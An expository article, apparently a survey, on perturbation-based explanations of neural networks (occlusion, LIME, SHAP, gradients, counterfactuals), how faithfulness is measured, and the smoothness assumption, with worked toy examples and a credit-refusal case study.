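# Faithfulness of perturbation-based explanations of neural networks and the smoothness assumption

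## How perturbation-based explanations work and what they take for granted

A perturbation-based explanation of a machine-learning model's output comes from changing the input and observing how the output changes. For example, an investigator covers part of a photograph, deletes a word from a review or alters the income on a loan application, then runs the model again and compares the two outputs. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) surveys such methods for images, video, text and software code. It gives the usual rule that a part of the input is important if removing it changes the output considerably.

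Perturbation-based methods are popular partly because they only require running the network, whatever its internal design. A large neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and it is hard to read a decision directly from them. Perturbing the input produces a record of the network's responses, but most people who want an explanation want to know how the network decides. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is true of the model's behaviour, whether or not it looks sensible to people.

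### What a classifier computes

Much of this work concerns classifiers, which take an input in the form of a list of numbers and return a score for each of several classes. The class with the largest score is the prediction. The image network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) is typical. It passes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through eight layers of arithmetic, the last of which turns the results into probabilities for 1,000 classes. The values just before that conversion are called logits. An explanation usually concerns the probability or the logit of one class, and "model score" here means whichever of these is being explained. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

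Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to record, and how to boil the recordings down to a summary. That summary is often an attribution, a list with one number per input feature. A very small model is enough to show how much the last choice matters. Let the score be

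f(x1, x2) = x1 + x1·x2

and let the input be (1, 1), where the score is 2. Removing a feature requires a baseline, a reference input that stands for the feature being absent. Here it is (0, 0), where the score is 0. Keeping only x1 gives f(1, 0) = 1, and keeping only x2 gives f(0, 1) = 0. So x2 contributes nothing by itself and adds 1 when x1 is already there.

### Occlusion

The oldest perturbation procedure for neural networks is also the simplest. It replaces one part of the input with something neutral, runs the model again, and subtracts the new score from the old. Zeiler and Fergus used it to test whether a network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply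 when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible.

In the small model, removing x1 lowers the score from 2 to 0, so its attribution is 2. Removing x2 lowers the score from 2 to 1, so its attribution is 1. The attributions add up to 3 although the score is only 2, because removing either feature eliminates the product x1·x2, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion can also understate the importance of redundant features. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may barely change the score. As Covert and colleagues note, a whole group of correlated features can get attributions near zero even though the group matters a great deal.

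The result also depends on the shape and size of the patch. Vedaldi, Fong and Patrick (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use an optimiser to search for the most influential mask of a given area.

### LIME

Occlusion changes one thing at a time. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes many at once and sorts out the contributions afterwards with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the network's responses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

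1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A mask, which is a list of ones and zeros, records which parts are present.
2. Sample masks at random and build the altered input for each. A missing word disappears and a missing patch turns grey.
3. Query the network on every altered input and record the score.
4. Weight each result by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
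5. Fit a linear surrogate to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of parts. Its coefficients are the attribution.

In a demonstration of LIME, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training set. The words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, featured prominently in LIME's explanation of one prediction. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

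The small model has only four masks, so no sampling is necessary. Fitting a linear surrogate to all four with equal weight gives −0.25 + 1.5·z1 + 0.5·z2, where z1 and z2 are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Each feature's coefficient is the average score with the feature present minus the average score without it, which is (1 + 2)/2 − 0 = 1.5 for x1 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x2. The surrogate misses each of the four true scores by 0.25 because a linear formula cannot reproduce a product.

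LIME's own weighting gives different coefficients, 1.73 and 0.73 when σ = 1. At that setting, the full input has weight 1, the two inputs with one feature missing have weight 0.37 each, and the baseline has weight 0.14. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the occlusion values, 2 and 1. This agrees with a general result of Covert and colleagues that the same linear fit returns the occlusion values exactly if only the full input and the inputs with one part missing have nonzero weight.

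The choice of model score also affects the explanation. LIME as first published fits a linear surrogate to a probability, so the surrogate can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes fitting the logit as the more natural match, though the coefficients then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the model's final decision. If f is a logit in a two-class network, for example, the probabilities are 0.88 for the full input, 0.50 without x1 and 0.73 without x2. Occlusion on the logit makes x1 twice as important as x2, while occlusion on the probability makes it about two and a half times as important.

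### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In explanations, the features are the players and the score is the payoff. The method starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and records how much the score changes with each addition. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

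Two features can be added in two orders. If x1 comes first, it contributes 1, and x2 then contributes 1. If x2 comes first, it contributes 0, and x1 then contributes 2. The averages are 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which add up to the full score of 2. In effect, the product term, worth 1, is split evenly between the two features. With d features, a feature's contribution when added to a set S of others has weight |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!, which is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before it.

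Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods under this scheme and named the result SHAP. They proved that, among attributions that take the form of a linear formula in the mask, only the Shapley values have three properties together:

- Local accuracy: the attributions plus a constant add up to the model score.
- Missingness: a feature absent from the input receives zero.
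- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

They also showed that a LIME-style linear fit returns the Shapley values if the masks are weighted correctly. For M parts, a mask with k of them present has weight (M − 1)/(C(M, k)·k·(M − k)), where C(M, k) is the number of masks with k parts present. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so the surrogate must match the true score at the baseline and at the input. In the small model, the coefficients must therefore add up to 2, and under that constraint 1.5 and 0.5 fit the other two masks best.

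The equal-weight fit gave the same pair of values only because there are two features. Equal weighting produces the Banzhaf value from game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over sets of other features rather than over the orders in which features can be added. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the score unassigned.

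Exact computation requires evaluating the model on every subset of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical versions rely on sampling. They also need a rule for representing absent features. SHAP averages the model's score over the values that the missing features could take given those that are present. That average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee allow two simplifications, treating the features as independent and the model as linear.

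Changing the baseline also changes the attributions. With (1, 0) as the baseline, x1 equals its baseline value and receives 0, while x2 receives 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same change of baseline for the function x1·x2 and regard both results as valid, each for its own comparison.

### The gradient

The perturbations so far have been large, since they removed features entirely. Perturbations can also be small. As the change in a feature shrinks toward zero, the change in the score divided by the change in the feature approaches the derivative. The derivatives for all the features make up the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced gradient maps for image networks. Near a given image, a linear function approximates the class score, and its slopes show which pixels need the least change to affect the score the most.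 Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, far less work than thousands of queries.

For the small model, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 + x2, which is 2 at (1, 1), and the derivative with respect to x2 is x1, which is 1. These match the occlusion values because f is a straight line along each axis. If the first term were x1², occlusion would still give 2 for x1, but the gradient would give 3. Even for the original f, the straight-line formula is accurate only near (1, 1). Extended to the baseline, it gives a score of −1, where the true score is 0.

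### The smallest change that alters the decision

The search can also run the other way: fix the outcome, and look for the change that produces it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. A statement of this kind is a counterfactual explanation. To find one for an input x and a desired score y′, they look for a new input x′ that minimises

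λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. They raise λ until the score is close enough to the target.

Suppose the small model approves a case only if its score is above 1. If distance is the sum of the changes to the two features, the smallest change that brings (1, 1) to the boundary halves x1 and leaves x2 alone. With straight-line distance, the nearest boundary point is about (0.54, 0.87), so both features change.

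The choice has larger effects on real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for the change that would lower one student's slightly above-average prediction to the average. When they used a squared distance on the raw numbers and restricted race to its two permitted values, the change they found lowered the student's earlier grade-point average from 3.1 to 1.5 and left the entrance exam score almost the same. After they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the grade-point average barely changed and the exam score fell from 39 to 34.

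An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that greatly changes the model's output. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) defines the minimal perturbation as the smallest change, under a chosen measure of size, that moves the input into another class while keeping it valid, for instance with pixel values between 0 and 1. Attacks approximate this change because computing it exactly is infeasible for realistic networks. Wachter and colleagues call the result a counterfactual "by a different name", although adversarial methods tend to spread tiny changes over many variables, whereas a counterfactual that is useful to a person changes only a few.

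The changes can be so small that people cannot tell the altered pictures from the originals, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports for some image collections. Random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that Szegedy and colleagues, in early work on the phenomenon, used optimisation because adversarial images are so rare among the images close to a given one. Some researchers also use adversarial perturbations themselves as explanations.

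### Several correct answers

| Procedure | x1 | x2 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | How far does the score fall if this feature alone goes? |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | How fast does the score respond to a tiny change in this feature? |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | What is this feature's share of the rise from 0 to 2, averaged over orders? |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | How much higher is the average score with this feature than without it? |
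| Smallest total change to reach a score of 1 | −0.5 | 0 | What is the least that would have to change? |

The entries in the table are all correct, but they measure different things. Losing x2 would lower the score by 1. When dividing credit for the score, there is good reason to give x2 only 0.5, since it adds nothing without x1. The smallest change that would alter the decision does not involve x2 at all. The question "How important is x2?" therefore has no single answer until the person asking specifies which of these they mean.

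In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. It summarises something complicated in a few numbers, and is useful to the extent that people know which question they can answer with it. They think counterfactuals meet this standard but feature attributions mostly do not, because many methods claim to measure "importance" and return different results.

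### From a changed output to a claim about the network

The numbers in the table are indisputable as arithmetic, but they describe only a handful of runs, and people usually use them to draw conclusions about how the network decides. For example, they go from "the probability fell when the grey square covered the dog's face" to "the network recognises pomeranians by their faces". That inference requires four premises.

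1. The network is smooth between the tested points. Every attribution in the table comes from the corners of a square and the slope at one corner. Adding 10·sin(πx1)·sin(πx2) to f would leave all of those attributions exactly as they are, and would raise the score at the centre of the square from 0.75 to 10.75. The premise is that the network has no hidden hills of this kind, so that the tested points are a fair guide to what lies between them.

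2. The network has not overfitted. It has learned regularities that hold for new data, and its responses around an input do not come from peculiarities of particular training examples. Ivanovs and colleagues contrast a model that identifies a plane by its wings and fuselage with one that has memorised irrelevant quirks which happen to recur in the test data. Their example of the latter is a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag on some of the photographs.

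3. Behaviour in the neighbourhood extends further. In the small model the slope for x2 equals x1, so it is 1 at the input under study, 0 wherever x1 is 0, and negative wherever x1 is negative. To speak of how the network decides in general is to suppose that what holds around one input holds across many. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local fidelity for a LIME explanation, and they propose explaining a set of representative inputs to people who want a wider view.

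4. Responses to altered inputs are meaningful. A network returns a score for any list of numbers of the right length, including a photograph with a grey square where a face should be. The premise is that this score reflects the absence of the face, and not the presence of a grey square. Sarpong and Commey give the bare form of the problem: if x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur, yet occlusion and the usual Shapley calculation both depend on them.

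The procedures depend on the premises to different degrees. A gradient depends little on the fourth premise, because it uses no grey squares and hardly departs from the original input. It depends heavily on the first and third, because it is measured at a single point. Occlusion depends less on those two and more on the fourth, since the altered inputs can be far from anything in the training data. A counterfactual depends on none of the four if the claim is only that this particular change would have altered this particular decision.

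## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how a model arrived at a particular output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes what the explanation should represent as the model's "true reasoning process". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes it as the model's behaviour for that input. Reasoning happens inside the network, while behaviour is the pattern of outputs it returns for different inputs. Perturbing an input reveals only behaviour, so the usual measures of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model's outputs.

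### Plausibility, correctness and stability

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as independent of whether the model was right and whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the actual basis for the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

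An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human ratings of explanations nor human-marked evidence.

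*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) measured both properties on seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On film reviews, it compared LIME with attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine information from different words. Attention agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for the words that attention ranked highest. The same pattern held on four other datasets, while LIME did better on both measures on the remaining two.

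Faithfulness is also separate from the model's correctness. A faithful explanation of a bad decision should show the bad reasons. In the newsgroup example, LIME highlighted "Posting" and "Host" as evidence about religion. The explanation looked absurd, but if the classifier did rely on those words, the fault was in the classifier.

Stability means that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. Some researchers treat instability as proof of unfaithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to an assumption that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Stability is not enough for faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but contains no information about the model. Stability may not be necessary either,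 because if a network's responses change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation should change with them. For this reason, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, would require robust scores only when the model itself is robust.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

In practice, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Three of the best-known proxies are defined below, where s(x) is the model score for input x.

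Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, treats an attribution as a forecast. Let φ be the attribution and I a perturbation, so that the altered input is x − I. The attribution forecasts that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast:

INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

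Here E is the average over perturbations drawn from a distribution that the investigator chooses. Lower values are better.

The distribution of perturbations largely determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient is optimal for vanishingly small changes to single features, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for removing groups of features with the SHAP weights. For example, the model x1 + x1·x2 at (1, 1) has occlusion attributions of (2, 1) and Shapley values of (1.5, 0.5). If each perturbation removes one feature, the occlusion attributions have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25. If the only perturbation removes both features, the output falls by 2, which equals the sum of the Shapley values. The occlusion attributions sum to 3, so their infidelity is 1.

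DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two measures for rationales. A rationale R is a set of features, such as the words of one sentence, offered as the reason for a prediction. Both measures use the probability of the predicted class as the model score.

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good rationale should have low sufficiency, because it supports the prediction without the rest of the text, and high comprehensiveness, because removing it undermines the prediction. For methods that score each word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and average the results. They offer both measures as a starting point and leave open how best to measure faithfulness.

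Both measures depend on how the model handles text with words removed, which makes them easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether a model's input is a full text, a bare rationale or a text with its rationale removed, and adjusts the model's output accordingly. On a dataset of clinical-trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's rationales from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's accuracy score on the task stayed at 58.2.

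### One rationale, opposite verdicts

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even when nobody is gaming them. Let the score be

s(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2)

at the input (1, 1), with 0 standing for an absent feature. The score is 1. Take the rationale {x1}. Keeping only x1 leaves the score at max(1, 0) = 1, so the sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. Removing x1 leaves max(0, 1) = 1, so the comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible value for this function and the same as for a rationale that names nothing at all.

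Replacing the maximum with the minimum reverses both results. Keeping only x1 now gives min(1, 0) = 0, so the sufficiency is 1, the worst possible. Removing x1 also gives 0, so the comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible. The results change because the maximum behaves like "or", where either feature is enough, while the minimum behaves like "and", where both are needed.

Naming both features satisfies both measures in both cases, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a rationale that includes the whole input always has perfect sufficiency. Attributions have a similar problem. For the maximum, occlusion gives each feature 0, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each.

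Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also conflict with both of the other measures. They construct a model with four features, each present or absent, and compare three attributions for the input in which all four are present. The model's score for this input is 20, and removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They compute infidelity from these single removals only, and each rationale consists of the two features with the highest attributions.

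| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The measures conflict even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score. They conflict because the features interact. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 on its own lowers the score most, but keeping only those two gives a score of just 1.

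### What the measures leave open

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are mostly not measurement error. They write each measure as a "faithfulness functional" with three components:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs, or a distribution over them, on which to run the model.
- The assessment is a rule for how far the model's response to each comparison favours the explanation.
- The aggregation is the way of combining the assessments into one number, usually their average.

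Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the input without the rationale, and a larger fall in the score is better. Sufficiency uses the rationale alone as its comparison, and a smaller fall is better. Infidelity draws its comparisons at random, assesses each by the negative squared prediction error, and averages the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this way, and each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The scheme excludes tests that retrain the network, such as ROAR.

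An explanation by itself does not determine these choices. "The reason is x1" could mean that the score depends on x1, or that x1 is enough for the score. For the maximum, only the second is true. The rationale is therefore neither accurate nor inaccurate until somebody settles which meaning is intended. For this reason, Shanklin and colleagues see faithfulness as a single, incompletely specified requirement, and they expect the setting in which people use an explanation to supply the rest.

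This is persuasive for the eight measures, though some of the agreement among them is inevitable because the framework only includes measures that evaluate an explanation by the model's scores. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation disagrees about what counts as evidence, and no choice of comparisons would settle that disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rival conceptions are possible and limit their conclusion to the kind of measures they cover.

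### Reasons for refusing credit

The case study is lending, where the law requires faithful explanations. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules says that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not prescribe a method for choosing them. One purpose of the requirement is to discourage discrimination, which it could not do if lenders were free to give an innocuous reason in place of the real one. Another is to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

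Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for producing these notices, and the company later filed a patent application for it. Each applicant's score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. The procedure groups related features into factors such as credit history. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to ranking notices by a particular faithfulness measure, and then ask whether the setting justifies the choices in that measure.

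They find good grounds for using a reference profile close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application it could have approved, and one of the official example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but the researchers' own illustration used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

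Interactions between factors are harder to explain faithfully. Suppose that a short credit history and high utilisation (use of a large part of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet removing high utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than removing either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

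Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rank the notices differently in this case. Correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while correcting delinquency and utilisation lowers them by 7, so a notice that names delinquency and utilisation scores higher on comprehensiveness. But delinquency and inquiries by themselves add 5.5 to the log-odds, while delinquency and utilisation by themselves add only 3, so the Shapley notice scores higher on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness seems more useful here for an applicant looking for a mistake to correct.

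It would not always do so for single corrections. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one changes nothing, as with the maximum. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason against using the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they offer no rule to replace it.

### Defining faithfulness by the gradient

Others have tried to fix the concept once and for all. Potyka and colleagues do so for models whose inputs vary continuously and whose output is differentiable, meaning that close enough to any input it is nearly a linear function. Their qualitative requirement is that a feature with a positive score should raise the output when it increases, and a feature with a negative score should lower it. Their quantitative requirement is that, for a small change h in the input,

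s(x + h) = s(x) + h·φ + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0

The error e(h) must shrink faster than the change h. If the error only had to approach zero, any attribution would count as faithful, because every term that involves h approaches zero as h does.

Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is the only attribution that meets the quantitative requirement. If an attribution φ and the gradient g both meet it, subtracting one equation from the other shows that h·(φ − g)/‖h‖ goes to zero as h approaches zero from any direction, which is possible only if φ = g. The proof is sound, but the requirement is essentially the textbook definition of a gradient, so how compelling the result is depends on the case for defining faithfulness this way.

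The guarantee is also local. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that squares its single feature and converts the result to a probability. The probability is 0.56 at −0.5, falls to 0.50 at 0 and rises to 0.73 at 1. At −0.5, the gradient correctly indicates that increasing the feature lowers the probability, but past 0, increasing it raises the probability. The theory guarantees that the sign of a nonzero gradient is right within some region around each input, but doesn't specify the region's size. For the maximum function, this region can be very small. The gradient doesn't exist at (1, 1). At (1.01, 1) it is (1, 0), which attributes all of the influence to x1, although removing x1 lowers the score by only 0.01.

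Potyka and colleagues tested several explanation methods on logistic regression, where the model's weights show the true direction and order of the features' effects. Across three datasets, the rank correlation between LIME's scores and the weights was between 0.976 and 1.000. For SHAP it was between −0.073 and 0.272, and they concluded that SHAP did not capture the model's behaviour at all.

That conclusion seems too strong. For a linear score, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the baseline. A feature with a large weight therefore has a Shapley value of zero if it equals its baseline value, which is correct if the question is how the input differs from the baseline.

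*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite bias in a popular test that removes features in order of their attributions and tracks the score. On linear models, the test ranked the gradient barely above random numbers. Consider the score 3·x1 + x2 at (−1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The gradient rightly puts x1 first, but removing x1 raises the score from −2 to 1, which counts against the gradient in this test. Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by accounting for the signs of the attribution and the perturbation. Their corrected measure needed 40 model evaluations, compared with the 640 they used to estimate infidelity reliably from random samples.

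In both experiments, then, a method did badly on a simple model largely because the test matched a different question.

### Agreement with interventions

A more recent definition uses larger changes than the gradient does and adds a condition about training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful, relative to a chosen set of interventions on the model or its input, if it meets two conditions:

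- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within a fixed tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included interventions of that kind, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement is similar to low infidelity, but it limits every error rather than the average error. It depends heavily on which interventions are in the set. In the small model, the occlusion values predict the effect of each single removal perfectly but are off by 1 for the joint removal. Validity is the newer idea, and it addresses the problem of the unfamiliar grey square in occlusion.

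Most methods in use fall short of this standard. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail on agreement, because sensitivity to a tiny change in a feature does not necessarily predict the effect of removing it. Occlusion and SHAP fail on validity, because their usual baselines are unlike anything in the training data.

The definition comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to satisfy it. Its Steerling-8B was trained on partly masked text, so an input with missing words resembles its training data. The company was unlikely to propose a definition that its own approach would fail, though this does not make the definition wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it with the same tests that apply to every other explanation.

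Two networks could return identical scores for every possible input even if only one saw masked inputs in training. The same attribution would describe both equally well, but if faithfulness depends on training with masked inputs, it would be faithful to only one of them. It may be clearer to use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour, and "validity" for whether the model's behaviour on altered inputs is worth explaining.

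### Networks whose reasons are known

All of these measures would be easier to judge if the true reasons behind a network's outputs were known. One approach is to train a network on artificial data in which only certain features determine the answer, but this does not guarantee that the network uses those features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on images where objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre.

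Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and outputs the patch colour that covers the most pixels. Small groups of units each detect one exact colour, and later layers count the detections. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, similar in size to a small conventional image network. Every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally. Pixels of the output colour count for the answer, pixels of the other patch colours count against it, and background pixels are irrelevant.

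Each method's attributions were compared with these known facts, using a score that combines how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area it covers. The pass mark was 0.5 out of 1.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values | Passed at finding relevant pixels; failed at telling support from opposition |
| LIME | Passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into patches |
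| Occlusion | Passed with the true background colour as the baseline; failed with black |
| Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input | Passed with the true background colour as the baseline; failed with black |
| Optimised masks | Passed at finding supporting pixels, but also included many others |

The failures with a black baseline occurred even though the true background was almost black, at 20 out of 255 in each colour channel. An ordinary photograph has no "true" baseline.

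Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check the measures of faithfulness. They ranked the attribution methods by the known facts and by three perturbation-based measures, then correlated the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network. One ignores unfamiliar colours, while the other has extra units that respond to them unpredictably, to imitate how a trained network might react to strange inputs.

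| Measure | Correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Correlation, unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add pixels back in order of attribution | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion: remove pixels in order of attribution | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N: compare summed attributions with score changes | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unpredictable responses made every measure less reliable and insertion almost useless. Even without them, insertion and deletion indicated only moderately well which methods had found the right pixels.

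It is uncertain how far the results carry over to trained networks. Zhang and colleagues ran the same attribution methods on VGG16, a standard network trained on photographs, and saw similar patterns. DeepSHAP, for example, gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. But they checked sample images by eye and had no known reasons for the network's outputs to compare the explanations with. The study also covers only older image networks, not the transformers behind current language models.

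A failure is still informative, because a method that is supposed to work on any network should work on this one, but a pass is weaker evidence. The hand-built network is also far from smooth, and its output can change abruptly. Each colour detector responds fully at one exact value and not at all one step away on the 255-step scale, so a barely visible change of shade removes a patch from the count. A trained network may respond more gradually, so a slightly wrong baseline would matter less than it did here.

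## What the smoothness assumption says

The smoothness assumption is that a network's score changes gradually enough between the tested inputs. "Gradually enough" can be defined precisely in several ways. A function can satisfy one definition and fail another, and the same queries support different conclusions under different definitions.

### Why queries are not enough by themselves

Unless the model is restricted in some way, its score at any input that hasn't been queried could be anything, as the hidden hill added to the small model illustrated.

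A limit on steepness rules out tall, narrow peaks in the score, but estimating the score everywhere can still require a huge number of queries. Suppose a model has ten features, each between 0 and 1, and its score never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. Cubes one-tenth as wide as this ten-dimensional box would divide it into 10^10 pieces. Even if every query returns zero, the score could rise to 0.05 or fall to −0.05 at the centre of a cube that contains no query, and return to zero at its faces, without breaking the limit. Fewer than 10^10 queries would leave at least one cube empty, so no method could guarantee an error below 0.05 at every input. Making 10^10 queries at a thousand per second would take almost four months.

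Determining a linear function of ten features takes only 11 queries, one for the constant and one for each slope. The gap between this number and the size of the grid widens quickly as the number of features grows. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a linear function takes 150,529 queries and the grid takes 10^150,528. A method that returns coefficients after a few thousand queries must assume much more than a limit on steepness, or it can support only a weaker claim.

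A weaker claim, about the score's average over the box, requires no smoothness. If the score lies between 0 and 1, about 740 random queries are enough to estimate this average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. A spike inside a single cube barely changes the average, because the cube is one ten-billionth of the box's volume.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for any model with yes-or-no features. The explanation is a linear formula that uses at most k features and matches the model's score exactly at the original input. Each feature of a randomly altered input keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), where the user chooses c. Among the altered inputs to which the formula gives the original score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the original score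 is at most (1 + e^(−c))^k times the formula's average squared error over all altered inputs.

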